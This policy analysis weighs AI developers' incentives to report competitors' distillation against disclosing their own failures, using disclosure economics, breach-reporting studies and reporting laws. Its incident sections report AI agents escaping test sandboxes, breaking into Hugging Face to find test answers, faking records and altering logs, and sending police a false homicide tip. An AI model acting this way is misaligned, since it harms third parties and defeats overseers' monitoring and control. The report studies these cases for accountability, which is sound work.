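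## What do economics and other industries lead us to expect?

US policymakers learned much of what they know about distillation from companies that chose to report it. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied when companies volunteer information. Records from other industries also show what kinds of news companies hide and how often their complaints about competitors turn out to be right.

### Why silence ought to look suspicious

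In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, companies will disclose even their bad news. Suppose five AI developers had 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 serious safety failures last year. Officials know that each company knows its own number, and they can check any number a company reports. If all five keep quiet, officials will assume that each had 2, the average.

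The companies with 0 and 1 disclose because that makes them look better than the average of 2. The other three average 3, so the company with 2 discloses too. The remaining two average 3.5, so the company with 3 also discloses. Officials can then work out that the last silent company had 4.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes what economists call "unravelling", in which the company with the best news discloses first and everyone else's silence then looks worse. If companies behaved this way, the government would hardly need reporting laws.

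### Why companies keep quiet anyway

Robert Verrecchia pointed out in 1983 that disclosure often has a cost, even when the news is good. Suppose four developers have 1, 2, 3 and 4 failures, and officials assume that each developer that keeps quiet has the average number for the quiet group. Each failure that officials believe in costs a developer $10 million in goodwill, and disclosing costs another $12 million in legal fees and technical details that help competitors. The developer with 1 failure still discloses, because it loses $22 million that way and would lose $25 million if all four kept quiet. The developer with 2 failures keeps quiet, because it would lose $32 million by disclosing and only $30 million by staying in the quiet group. Officials then can't tell it apart from the developers with 3 and 4, which can keep quiet too.

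Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that companies may hide bad news even when disclosure is free, if outsiders can't tell whether they know anything. Suppose each developer has only an even chance of having monitored its models well enough to know how many failures it had, and otherwise has nothing to disclose. Officials who reason correctly will then assume that a silent company had about 2.4 failures, so a developer that knows it had 3 or 4 does better by saying nothing.

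Dye's assumption fits AI developers well. When officials hear nothing about a developer's internal tests, it may be because nothing went wrong, or because the developer missed a problem or is hiding one. This uncertainty also gives developers a reason not to look hard for problems, since nobody can accuse them of hiding what they didn't know.

*Silence is Safest* adds that companies may also keep quiet because they don't know what their audience wants to hear. A developer that tells Congress its new model is very good at hacking might impress one senator and alarm another.

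### Raising rivals' costs

These theories cover what a company discloses about itself. A 1983 paper by Steven Salop and David Scheffman can help explain why a company would volunteer information about somebody else. They showed that a company can profit by raising its competitors' costs, without improving its own product or cutting its prices.

*Misuse of the Antitrust Laws* (Snyder and Kauper, 1991) explains that each company sells to the customers its competitors don't supply. Suppose customers would buy 100 units of a service at $10 each, and the competitors supply 60 of them. If a new rule raises the competitors' costs so that they offer only 45 at that price, the company can sell 55 units instead of 40, or charge more. It can gain from the rule even if its own costs also rise.

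Persuading the government to impose such a rule is attractive because the government then enforces it. It is also usually lawful, since American courts protect lobbying from antitrust suits under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine. Snyder and Kauper mention a case in which Budget accused larger car rental companies of bribing airport officials to control the floor space for rental desks. Budget lost because the court held that the doctrine covered its competitors' efforts to influence the officials.

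Snyder and Kauper argue that this strategy works only when a company has market power and barriers keep new competitors out, because otherwise customers go elsewhere. If Chinese models became expensive or unavailable, some of their users would switch to another cheap open-weight model instead of paying for Claude or ChatGPT. OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore gain less than the Chinese companies lost.

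### A worked example

The following figures are invented, but they show how differently a developer might treat its own failures and a competitor's misconduct.

Suppose a policy would be worth $400 million to the developer, and reporting a competitor raises the chance of that policy by 5 percentage points. The report is then worth 5% of $400 million, or $20 million. Admitting that the competitor got past its defences costs the developer $5 million in embarrassment, leaving a net gain of $15 million. Reporting would be worthwhile as long as it raised the chance of the policy by more than 1.25 percentage points.

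Now suppose the developer discovers a serious failure of its own. Reporting it would cost $50 million. If the developer hides it, there is a 20% chance that someone finds out, in which case the developer pays a $1 million fine and loses $100 million of its customers' and regulators' trust. The expected cost of hiding is

$$0.20 \times (\$1\text{ million} + \$100\text{ million}) = \$20.2\text{ million}$$

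so silence is cheaper by almost $30 million. It stays cheaper until the chance of discovery reaches $50/101$, or about 50%.

| Change to the example | Expected cost of hiding | Cost of reporting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20.2 million | $50 million | Hide |
| Fine of $10 million | $22 million | $50 million | Hide |
| Fine of $200 million | $60 million | $50 million | Report |
| 60% chance of discovery | $60.6 million | $50 million | Report |
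| 40% chance of discovery and a fine of $30 million | $52 million | $50 million | Report |
| Confidential reporting, which does less damage | $20.2 million | $15 million | Report |

At a 20% chance of discovery, the fine would have to exceed $150 million to make reporting worthwhile, far more than the fines in current state AI laws. Better detection does more than a larger fine because it also makes the loss of trust more likely, so inspections or whistleblower protection might be more effective. Letting companies report in confidence could also work, though the public would then learn less.

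The result depends heavily on the $100 million figure for lost trust, which may be too high. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) found no evidence that demand fell after a large data breach at a major American retailer. If exposure cost the developer only $20 million in lost trust, hiding would cost at most $21 million, even if discovery were certain. But reporting would then probably cost less than $50 million too, since much of that cost is also lost trust.

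These incentives can affect what a developer reports even if nobody there deliberately weighs them. A policy team that wants tighter export controls will be glad to write to Congress about a Chinese competitor, but a report on the company's own failure probably needs its lawyers' approval first.

### What companies hide about cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are a good test of these theories, because they embarrass the victim and outsiders often can't see them. Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne's *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises their study of 276 incidents at 156 listed American companies between 2010 and 2015. They compared 143 attacks that companies disclosed themselves with 47 that companies knew about but withheld until an outsider discovered them. They classified the other 86 as immaterial, so the companies had no duty to disclose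 them.

In the month after the news came out, share prices fell by an average of 0.72% for the disclosed attacks and 3.56% for the hidden ones. Companies had apparently disclosed the milder attacks and hidden the worse ones, as Dye's theory predicts. Investors may also have been punishing the companies for hiding the attacks, which would make the hidden ones look worse than they were. The researchers tried to correct for this and still found a difference. The hidden attacks also scored slightly higher on an index of severity based on the amount and type of data stolen.

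From the same figures, they estimated how suspicious investors must be before managers will disclose an attack. If the losses from disclosed attacks are spread evenly between zero and the worst loss that managers will admit to, that worst loss is twice the average, or 1.44%. A manager who stays silent loses the average damage of a hidden attack, 3.56%, multiplied by the probability that investors think there has been one. The two are equal when

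$$p = \frac{2 \times 0.72}{3.56} \approx 0.40$$

Managers therefore disclosed when investors already thought there was about a 40% chance of an attack. The estimate is rough, and its closeness to the 50% in the worked example is a coincidence, but it suggests that companies come forward mostly when others already suspect an attack. The companies that hid attacks also had fewer financial analysts following them, about 10 on average compared with 14 for those that disclosed, so they had less reason to expect discovery.

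Clear legal duties to report seem to help. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade on news of a cyberattack before disclosing it when state law clearly required them to report it. When disclosure depended more on their own judgement, managers tended to trade on the news they were withholding.

Even when companies have a legal duty to report, they may file few reports. In the first year of a US rule that requires listed companies to disclose material cyberattacks, only 26 companies filed a report under it, according to the law firm Debevoise (2025). Nine of the 26 identified a material impact, two of them only in later amendments. Other companies disclosed incidents under a different heading, which doesn't require the incident to be material.

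*On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (Ali and Hicks, 2026) used freedom of information requests to count the cyber incidents that British operators of essential services had to report in 2024, and found 30. The National Cyber Security Centre knew of 89 significant incidents in its reporting year, which ended in August 2024. The two figures cover different periods and organisations, so the difference between them is not a count of broken rules. One likely reason for the difference is that operators must report only incidents that significantly disrupt a service. A hospital must report ransomware that shuts it down, but may not have to report a spy who quietly copies its files. All five cyberattacks on English healthcare that met the threshold were ransomware.

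Victims without a clear duty to report may disclose far less. CIO Dive reports that the security firm BlackFog counted 264 publicly disclosed ransomware attacks worldwide in the first quarter of 2026 and 2,160 undisclosed ones, which it found on websites where criminals list their victims. Criminals may exaggerate, and BlackFog sells protection against ransomware, but even if three quarters of the listings were false, undisclosed attacks would outnumber disclosed ones by about two to one.

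*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents in public databases to the securities filings of the companies involved. In half of the cases, the company had disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next regular filing. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves. But securities law only requires them to disclose what matters to investors, and many incidents that harm other people don't affect a large company's finances. The sample also covers only companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which excludes OpenAI and Anthropic.

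### How often competitors' complaints are right

The best figures on complaints come from customs enforcement. The US charges extra duties on some imports because their makers sold them too cheaply or received subsidies. When importers evade these duties, for example by lying about where the goods came from, American manufacturers lose sales. The manufacturers and others with a stake, such as trade associations and unions, can send evidence to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and ask it to investigate.

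Treasury OIG's *CBP Needs to Enhance its Monitoring and Tracking of the Outcomes* (2024), a government audit, tracked the 278 allegations filed in this way over two years. CBP upheld 83 and rejected 4 after a full investigation. Another 67 did not qualify for one, and the accusers withdrew 124. CBP therefore upheld 95% of the allegations it decided, but only 30% of all those filed. The lower figure may be too pessimistic, because a company that withdraws an allegation could still be right.

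The 95% may also be too high because importers may struggle to answer accusations they learn of late. In International Trade Today's *As EAPA Enforcement Grows, Process Seen 'Star Chamber Proceeding'* (2021), a trade lawyer complains that importers typically first hear of a case after CBP has accepted the allegation and imposed temporary measures. But importers can ask a separate office at CBP to examine the record afresh, and by October 2023 that office had confirmed 35 decisions and reversed 2, with 4 still pending.

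CBP also runs an online portal that anyone can use to report suspected violations. Over the same two years, the portal received 934 tips about unpaid duties, and CBP confirmed 68, or 7%. Some tips were duplicates or concerned small amounts, and the auditors found the records unreliable. Even so, CBP confirmed a much larger share of the formal complaints, probably in part because the accuser has to supply evidence.

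Customs officials value these complaints despite the accusers' motives. According to HSToday's *CBP Uncovers Record $1 Billion in Duty Evasion*, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) helps accusers submit complete allegations. Mondaq reports that the Justice Department has explicitly encouraged competitors to report customs fraud under the False Claims Act, which lets private parties sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered.

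Competitors' accusations have a much worse record in antitrust. Snyder and Kauper examined 74 lawsuits from 1973 to 1983 in which companies accused their competitors of illegally restraining trade, and they knew the outcome of 67. Dismissals ended 25 and settlements only 6, while 18 ended in an agreed order that probably gave the accuser little. Courts decided the other 18, and the defendant won 10 of those without a trial.

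Snyder and Kauper also judged the claims by economic criteria and found that only a small minority looked sound. In one weak case, a wine merchant complained about access to retail outlets but was really objecting to new competition from the supermarket chain Safeway, which had opened its own liquor stores. In a stronger case, a New York concrete company said that a competitor's joint venture with one of the area's two main suppliers had raised the price it paid for materials.

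The two researchers were sceptical of such lawsuits in general, and they worked from court files that were sometimes thin. But there is good reason to expect competitors' antitrust complaints to be weak. If a group of companies illegally fixes high prices, a competitor outside the group benefits, because it can raise its own prices or win customers by staying cheaper. A company is more likely to sue a competitor that has cut its prices or improved its product, and antitrust law is supposed to encourage both.

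Customs officers mostly settle questions of fact, such as where a shipment was made, and they can visit the factory to check. An antitrust court has to judge how a contract or merger affects a whole market. Anthropic's claim that Alibaba's operators used 25,000 fraudulent accounts resembles a customs complaint, because an investigator with access to the logs could check it. The claim that distillation explains China's progress is more like an antitrust claim, because it requires a judgment about a whole industry.

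### Lobbying with information

Officials often need information that only companies have. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how officials who know they lack expertise in technology policy get it from big technology companies, which have a stake in the answer. For a 2024 paper, Kevin Wei and co-authors interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences regulation. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials work on, came up in 15 interviews, and information management, in which companies control what officials get to know, came up in 9. The interviews show that concern about these tactics is widespread among experts, but they can't show how often companies use them.

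Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) found less reason for concern in public comments. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, they extracted the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. Companies therefore don't seem to be overwhelming agencies with technical literature.

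But counting citations misses the most important evidence here. A developer that describes its own server logs may cite nothing, and its private meetings with officials leave no public comment to count. Tran and colleagues also refer to a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency regulators, who particularly valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. A developer with unpublished figures on distillation has data that officials want and can't get from a university.

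Officials can learn from biased companies that disagree with each other, because each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. This doesn't always work. Nvidia, for example, mocked Anthropic's smuggling anecdotes but missed that they weren't about AI chips. Officials have even less of this help on distillation, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all benefit if Washington takes the problem seriously.

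### Why a self-interested report can still be true

In the worked example, the developer gains $15 million from a true report about its competitor. Suppose it invents the accusation instead, and would lose $100 million in trust if exposed. Lying is profitable only if the chance of exposure is below 15%. Even then, a developer with a true accusation to make would do better to make that one, since it brings the same benefit without the risk.

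Self-interest affects what a company chooses to report more than whether the report is true. A manufacturer that loses sales to a smuggler has a motive to complain and is likely to have noticed the smuggling. Similarly, a developer whose model is worth copying has a commercial reason to watch for copying and will probably detect any that occurs.

This argument is weaker for reports based on private server logs, where a lie is less likely to be exposed. The risk of exposure also does little to prevent exaggeration, because a company can overstate the size or harm of a real campaign and, if challenged, say it made an honest mistake.

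Even if every report is accurate, officials can get the wrong overall impression. If they hear about ten Chinese companies that broke the rules and no American ones, they may conclude that only Chinese companies break them, although the developers may have had no reason to report American companies.

### What to look for in the record

If these theories are right about OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies' reports on competitors should differ from their reports on themselves in ways outsiders can check.

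| What to compare | What self-interest predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Time from detection to report | Developers report competitors' misconduct sooner than their own failures | They report their own serious failures just as quickly |
| Who knew beforehand | Developers admit failures after outsiders notice them, or when discovery is likely | They reveal failures that nobody else could have found |
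| Seriousness | The failures they volunteer are milder than those outsiders uncover | They volunteer equally serious ones |
| Detail | They give names and numbers for competitors but describe their own failures vaguely | They describe both in similar detail |
| Choice of target | They report competitors whose punishment would support a policy they want | They also report companies when they have no policy to gain |
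| Legal duties | They report more of their own failures once the law clearly requires it | A new law makes little difference because they already reported them |

Some of these comparisons can mislead. A developer may have a good reason to report its own problems late, such as needing weeks to fix a security hole before it can safely describe it. Delays should also be measured from the day the developer detected the problem, but companies often don't publish that date. And if legal duties make little difference, that could be because developers ignore them.

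A developer may also gain from admitting a failure. Anthropic has asked for safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, and an account of its own model misbehaving would support that request and might also impress customers as honest. The best evidence against these theories would therefore be a serious failure that a developer reported quickly, even though nobody else was likely to discover it and the news weakened the case for a policy the developer wanted.

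## What have the same developers told the government about their own failures?

OpenAI and Anthropic themselves disclosed most of their known failures. The public rarely learns of such failures any other way, so this is only weak evidence that the companies are open about them. It is also often unclear what the companies told the government, as opposed to the victims or the public.

### The intrusion of 2023

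OpenAI did not tell the public or the FBI about the hacker who got into its internal messages in 2023, and the New York Times broke the story in 2024. The Blaze, summarising the newspaper's account, writes that executives decided not to announce the breach because the hacker had not accessed customer or partner information. They also assumed that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

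In 2023 OpenAI judged for itself whether a foreign adversary was involved. It may have been right, but the FBI was much better placed to find out. By January 2025, when the suspected culprit was DeepSeek, OpenAI was keen to work with the US government.

### Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal test of their hacking skills got onto the internet without permission. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for the test answers. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing whose agent it was.

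OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that an internal alert on 19 July led to an investigation, and that the two companies worked out the connection on 20 July. OpenAI (2026) announced it publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI made its disclosure one day after the discovery, which is very quick, but the delay is much longer counting from the earlier warnings it had received.

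| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days until 21 July |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices at around this time | 56 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity | 24 |
| 5 July | A second alert leads staff to a serious compromise of an internal server | 16 |
| 13 July | The break-in at Hugging Face ends | 8 |
| 19 July | A third alert starts the investigation | 2 |
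| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the break-in | 1 |

After the June alert, the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. After the 5 July alert, OpenAI took the server offline, and the next day it told JFrog, which makes the server's software, about the security hole. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the significance of what the agents were doing. If OpenAI's own account is accurate, it misunderstood the warnings rather than deciding to hide them. It concedes that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

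By 20 July OpenAI also had little chance of keeping the secret, because Hugging Face had found the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers in its own investigation. People familiar with the case told Reuters that OpenAI had noticed the hacking only after someone notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

In its first announcement, OpenAI was candid about the break-in, calling it "an unprecedented cyber incident", but left out the events of May and June. It wrote that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". The team did pick up an alert on OpenAI's own network, but Hugging Face had already caught the intruder. In the same announcement, OpenAI invited security teams to apply for access to its models.

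OpenAI described the earlier events, with dates, in its technical report on 26 August, 92 days after agents first reached the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the warnings OpenAI had missed or not acted on.

### Did OpenAI tell the government?

The White House learned of the incident quickly. According to Rozen, a Reuters reporter, an official said on 23 July that Kratsios had been briefed on it. The official did not say who had briefed him. The same day, The National (2026) asked the FBI whether OpenAI had told federal authorities, and the FBI declined to comment. OpenAI had not yet answered the newspaper's questions.

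Members of the House Homeland Security Committee asked OpenAI for a briefing on 31 July in a letter (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They were concerned that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect and stop the activity as it happened.

On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar and 28 colleagues sent Altman a letter asking 23 questions and requesting the logs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). They asked whether OpenAI had shared information about the incident with law enforcement, other developers or government agencies. They also asked how often its models had acted outside their authorised boundaries in the past year, and how many of those events it had disclosed to anyone.

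OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week after the deadline. It referred Casar to its technical report, a conference talk and an outside review, but did not release the logs. Two days later, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and wrote that it named no law enforcement or government agencies in response to the question about them.

OpenAI may still have told an agency, and its lawyers may have advised it not to discuss contacts with the FBI while the Hugging Face complaint was open. But when OpenAI describes its initial response in its technical report, it names Hugging Face, JFrog, the security firm CrowdStrike and two research organisations, and no government body. If OpenAI had promptly called the FBI, it would have had good reason to say so.

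METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI systems, conducted the outside review and found that the incident was larger than OpenAI's first announcement had suggested. About 1,200 agents had coordinated, and some 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Casar objected that OpenAI had chosen the reviewers and given them only six days of supervised access, and that they could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. The reviewers therefore could not investigate the events of May. METR listed as an open question whether the incident was part of a broader pattern.

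In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened his own investigation. He complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its report, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

OpenAI did make a policy request in connection with this failure, asking California to strengthen SB 53, the state's AI safety law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Self-interest alone doesn't easily explain the request. Stricter rules would also bind OpenAI's competitors, and smaller ones might find compliance harder to afford, but the rules would presumably force OpenAI to report failures like this one.

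### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic started looking for similar incidents two days after OpenAI's announcement. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company says it reviewed 141,006 test runs and by 24 July had found three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. Claude could reach the internet because Anthropic and the firm that built the tests had made a setup error.

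Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July, six days after the discovery. It could reach only two of them at first, and neither had noticed anything. In the most serious case, Claude had gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's data.

These disclosures are evidence against the suspicion that developers report only what hurts their competitors. Anthropic disclosed break-ins that the victims had missed, and it asked the government for nothing. The disclosure did Anthropic less harm because OpenAI's more dramatic incident was already in the news. Anthropic's post ended with four differences between the two companies' incidents, all favorable to Anthropic. One was that OpenAI's models had found a new security hole, while Claude had used a connection that somebody had left open.

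Anthropic's search missed a fourth break-in, from January. Its staff found it in August while collecting records for METR, and might not have found it without an outside review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search, of about 481 million records, which found nothing else as serious. Anthropic had notified everyone affected by the time this post appeared on 9 September.

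In another case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, found the problem. It reported on 4 August that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in nine of 43 test runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), 80 days later. AISI also reported two unauthorised actions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

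Rep. Greg Casar also sent Anthropic questions in August. According to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), Anthropic did not say how often its models had acted outside their limits or whether it had disclosed any such events to a government body.

### A false tip and 20 visa applications

In October, Anthropic said that its Claude Haiku 4.5 model had submitted an invented tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police website during an automated test on 18 July. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

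Anthropic told Philadelphia police about its AI's false homicide tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip, which they called "unacceptable". Anthropic's report came 81 days after the tip, which is closer to three months. Anthropic has not said when it found the tip, so it is unclear how long it knew before telling the police. Its representatives later met police officials, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026).

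On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and an official said the model had not compromised any agency's systems (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

The next day Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company wrote that it had briefed the White House and notified each agency involved, and that the effects had been minimal. It did not name the agencies, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The public learned the names from the police and the State Department.

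Anthropic told the government about an embarrassing incident involving its own model. Probably no one else would have connected a tip in a spam folder to the company. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, reported that the administration responded by saying it would require all AI companies to report such incidents.

Some of the incidents happened before Casar sent his questions in August. Anthropic may not have known about them when it replied. If it did know, it kept them from a member of Congress for at least five weeks.

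### Espionage and cryptography

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that hackers had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations worldwide and had succeeded in a small number of cases. It said in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that it had detected the campaign in mid-September, closed the accounts, notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

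The news was bad for Anthropic, because Claude had done most of the hackers' work and Anthropic's safeguards had not stopped it. No commercial competitor was involved, but Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which suited its argument that Washington should keep advanced technology out of China. The case is therefore weaker evidence against selective reporting than a similar attack by Canadian criminals would have been.

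The companies' warnings about cryptography are better evidence. In 2026 both companies told the US government that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that they had restricted access to the findings. According to the New York Times, the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research.

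These warnings hurt no competitor, and they gave the government a reason to restrict the companies' own work. But staying silent would have been very risky, since foreign spies might have found the same weaknesses or stolen the companies' notes. The findings are also good publicity for the models' capabilities, and discovering a flaw in someone else's cryptography is much less embarrassing than losing control of a model.

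### Reports on competitors and on themselves

| Report | Reporting delay | Recipient | Detail | Compelled? | Policy request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on DeepSeek, published April 2025 | Unknown | House China committee | Methods, but no dates or counts | No known duty | None in the published paragraph |
| OpenAI on DeepSeek and others, February 2026 | Unknown | House China committee | Methods, but no counts | No known duty | Government help against distillation |
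| Anthropic on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, February 2026 | Unknown | Public and unnamed authorities | Names and counts, but no dates | No known duty | Tighter export controls, coordinated action |
| Anthropic on Alibaba, June 2026 | 49 days from the first activity described, 5 from the last | Senators, White House officials | Name, dates and counts | No known duty | Tighter export controls, clearer antitrust rules |
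| OpenAI on the 2023 intrusion | Not reported; the press revealed it in 2024 | Neither the public nor the FBI | None | No known duty | None |
| OpenAI on Hugging Face, July 2026 | 56 days from the first breach, 1 from connecting the cases | Hugging Face and the public; direct contact with agencies unclear | Little at first, then a long technical report without logs | No, but the victim had gone to law enforcement | Later, a stricter California law |
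| Anthropic on its first three break-ins, July 2026 | About three months or more from the first, 6 days from discovery | Affected organisations and the public | Models, dates and methods, but no victims' names | No known duty | None |
| Anthropic on the false tip, October 2026 | 81 days from the tip; time from detection unknown | Police, White House and the public | The model and its message, but no agency's name | No known duty | None known |
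| Anthropic on espionage, November 2025 | About two months from detection | Affected organisations, authorities and the public | Methods and number of targets | No known duty | None known |
| Both on cryptography, 2026 | Unknown | US government | Mostly confidential | No known duty | None known |

Anthropic reported Alibaba 49 days after the first activity and five days after the last. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in 56 days after the first activity and eight days after the last. These delays do not show that the companies report competitors faster than they disclose their own failures.

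Anthropic's own failures took longer to become public, but for most of that time Anthropic hadn't noticed them. It admits that it could have monitored the tests as they ran and reviewed the records more thoroughly. Anthropic watches customers' accounts for distillation because distillation costs it money. It apparently had no comparable system for its own tests until OpenAI's announcement made undetected failures look more likely and more damaging. Companies' reports may therefore be biased more by what they look for than by what they decide to report.

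OpenAI and Anthropic gave more detail about some of their own failures than about their competitors' misconduct. OpenAI's technical report dates events to the day and sometimes to the hour, while the company's February 2026 memo about DeepSeek gives no counts. Anthropic promised to release a lightly redacted transcript of one break-in, but for distillation it published only one approximate prompt. This is partly because outsiders pressed OpenAI to explain itself, while no member of Congress is known to have demanded DeepSeek's account records from OpenAI.

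The developers' reports about Chinese companies differ most clearly from those about their own failures in who received them. The accusations against Chinese companies mostly went to committees and officials who could change the law. After the break-ins of July 2026, the developers told their victims and the public, and members of Congress had to ask whether they had told any agency. Anthropic's reports in October are an exception, though government agencies were among those affected.

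These findings are based on about ten reports from two companies and omit anything the companies told officials in private. For example, OpenAI might have gone to the FBI in July 2026, and either company might have reported a Chinese competitor years before the public heard of it. The largest gap is in failures that nobody has disclosed. The 2023 intrusion became public only because people spoke to a newspaper, and there is no way to count cases where nobody did.

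### What developers must now report

California's SB 53 requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. But Jonathan Snow, a senior official at that office, told a state hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why. Three of the law's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. A thief could therefore copy a model's trained parameters without triggering the duty to report, provided that nobody got hurt. The fourth category needs no injury, but an incident has to meet all of these conditions:

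- The model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.
- The way it does so shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena thought the Hugging Face attack might meet the first two conditions but would have difficulty meeting the third. They wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The outside reviewers later found agents faking records and trying to alter logs, which strengthens the case for deception, but published this 16 days after Snow gave his opinion. Officials may be unable to tell whether the law requires a report without the information that report would contain.

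The law firm O'Melveny says a developer that breaks the law faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The statute exempts the reports from public-records requests, though state officials may pass them to the federal government, according to CounselStack's copy. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. So OpenAI and Anthropic may have told California things about themselves that the public will never see.

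New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law would probably not have required OpenAI to report anything in July, because New York defines a critical safety incident exactly as California does. If the alert of 5 July had been reportable, the report would have been due by 8 July, three days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

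Illinois uses the same definition in SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its main new requirement is an annual independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Auditors could look for failures that a company has missed. This might help in cases like Anthropic's fourth break-in, which the company did not find in its first search.

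The federal rules are broader but vaguer. On 29 September the White House announced an accord with AI companies, and the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with them rather than regulate them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Ten days later, after Anthropic's disclosures, the White House's AI task force declared that reporting and fixing security incidents was a national security obligation. Aydogan notes that the statement specified no penalties. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold 2026) reported that it was the task force's first "action".

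On 3 December the White House set deadlines under the accord. Reuters reported that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The accord is voluntary, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that missed a deadline.

The European Union can impose much larger fines, of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts research, including the tests in which the models escaped.

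The Commission was acting on incidents that the companies had disclosed themselves. If it fines them, another developer with a similar failure may be tempted to keep quiet, unless it expects a larger fine for hiding the failure. American officials might also learn about failures at San Francisco companies from the investigations, because the AI Act, as Arnold and Llerena point out, lets the EU share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements.
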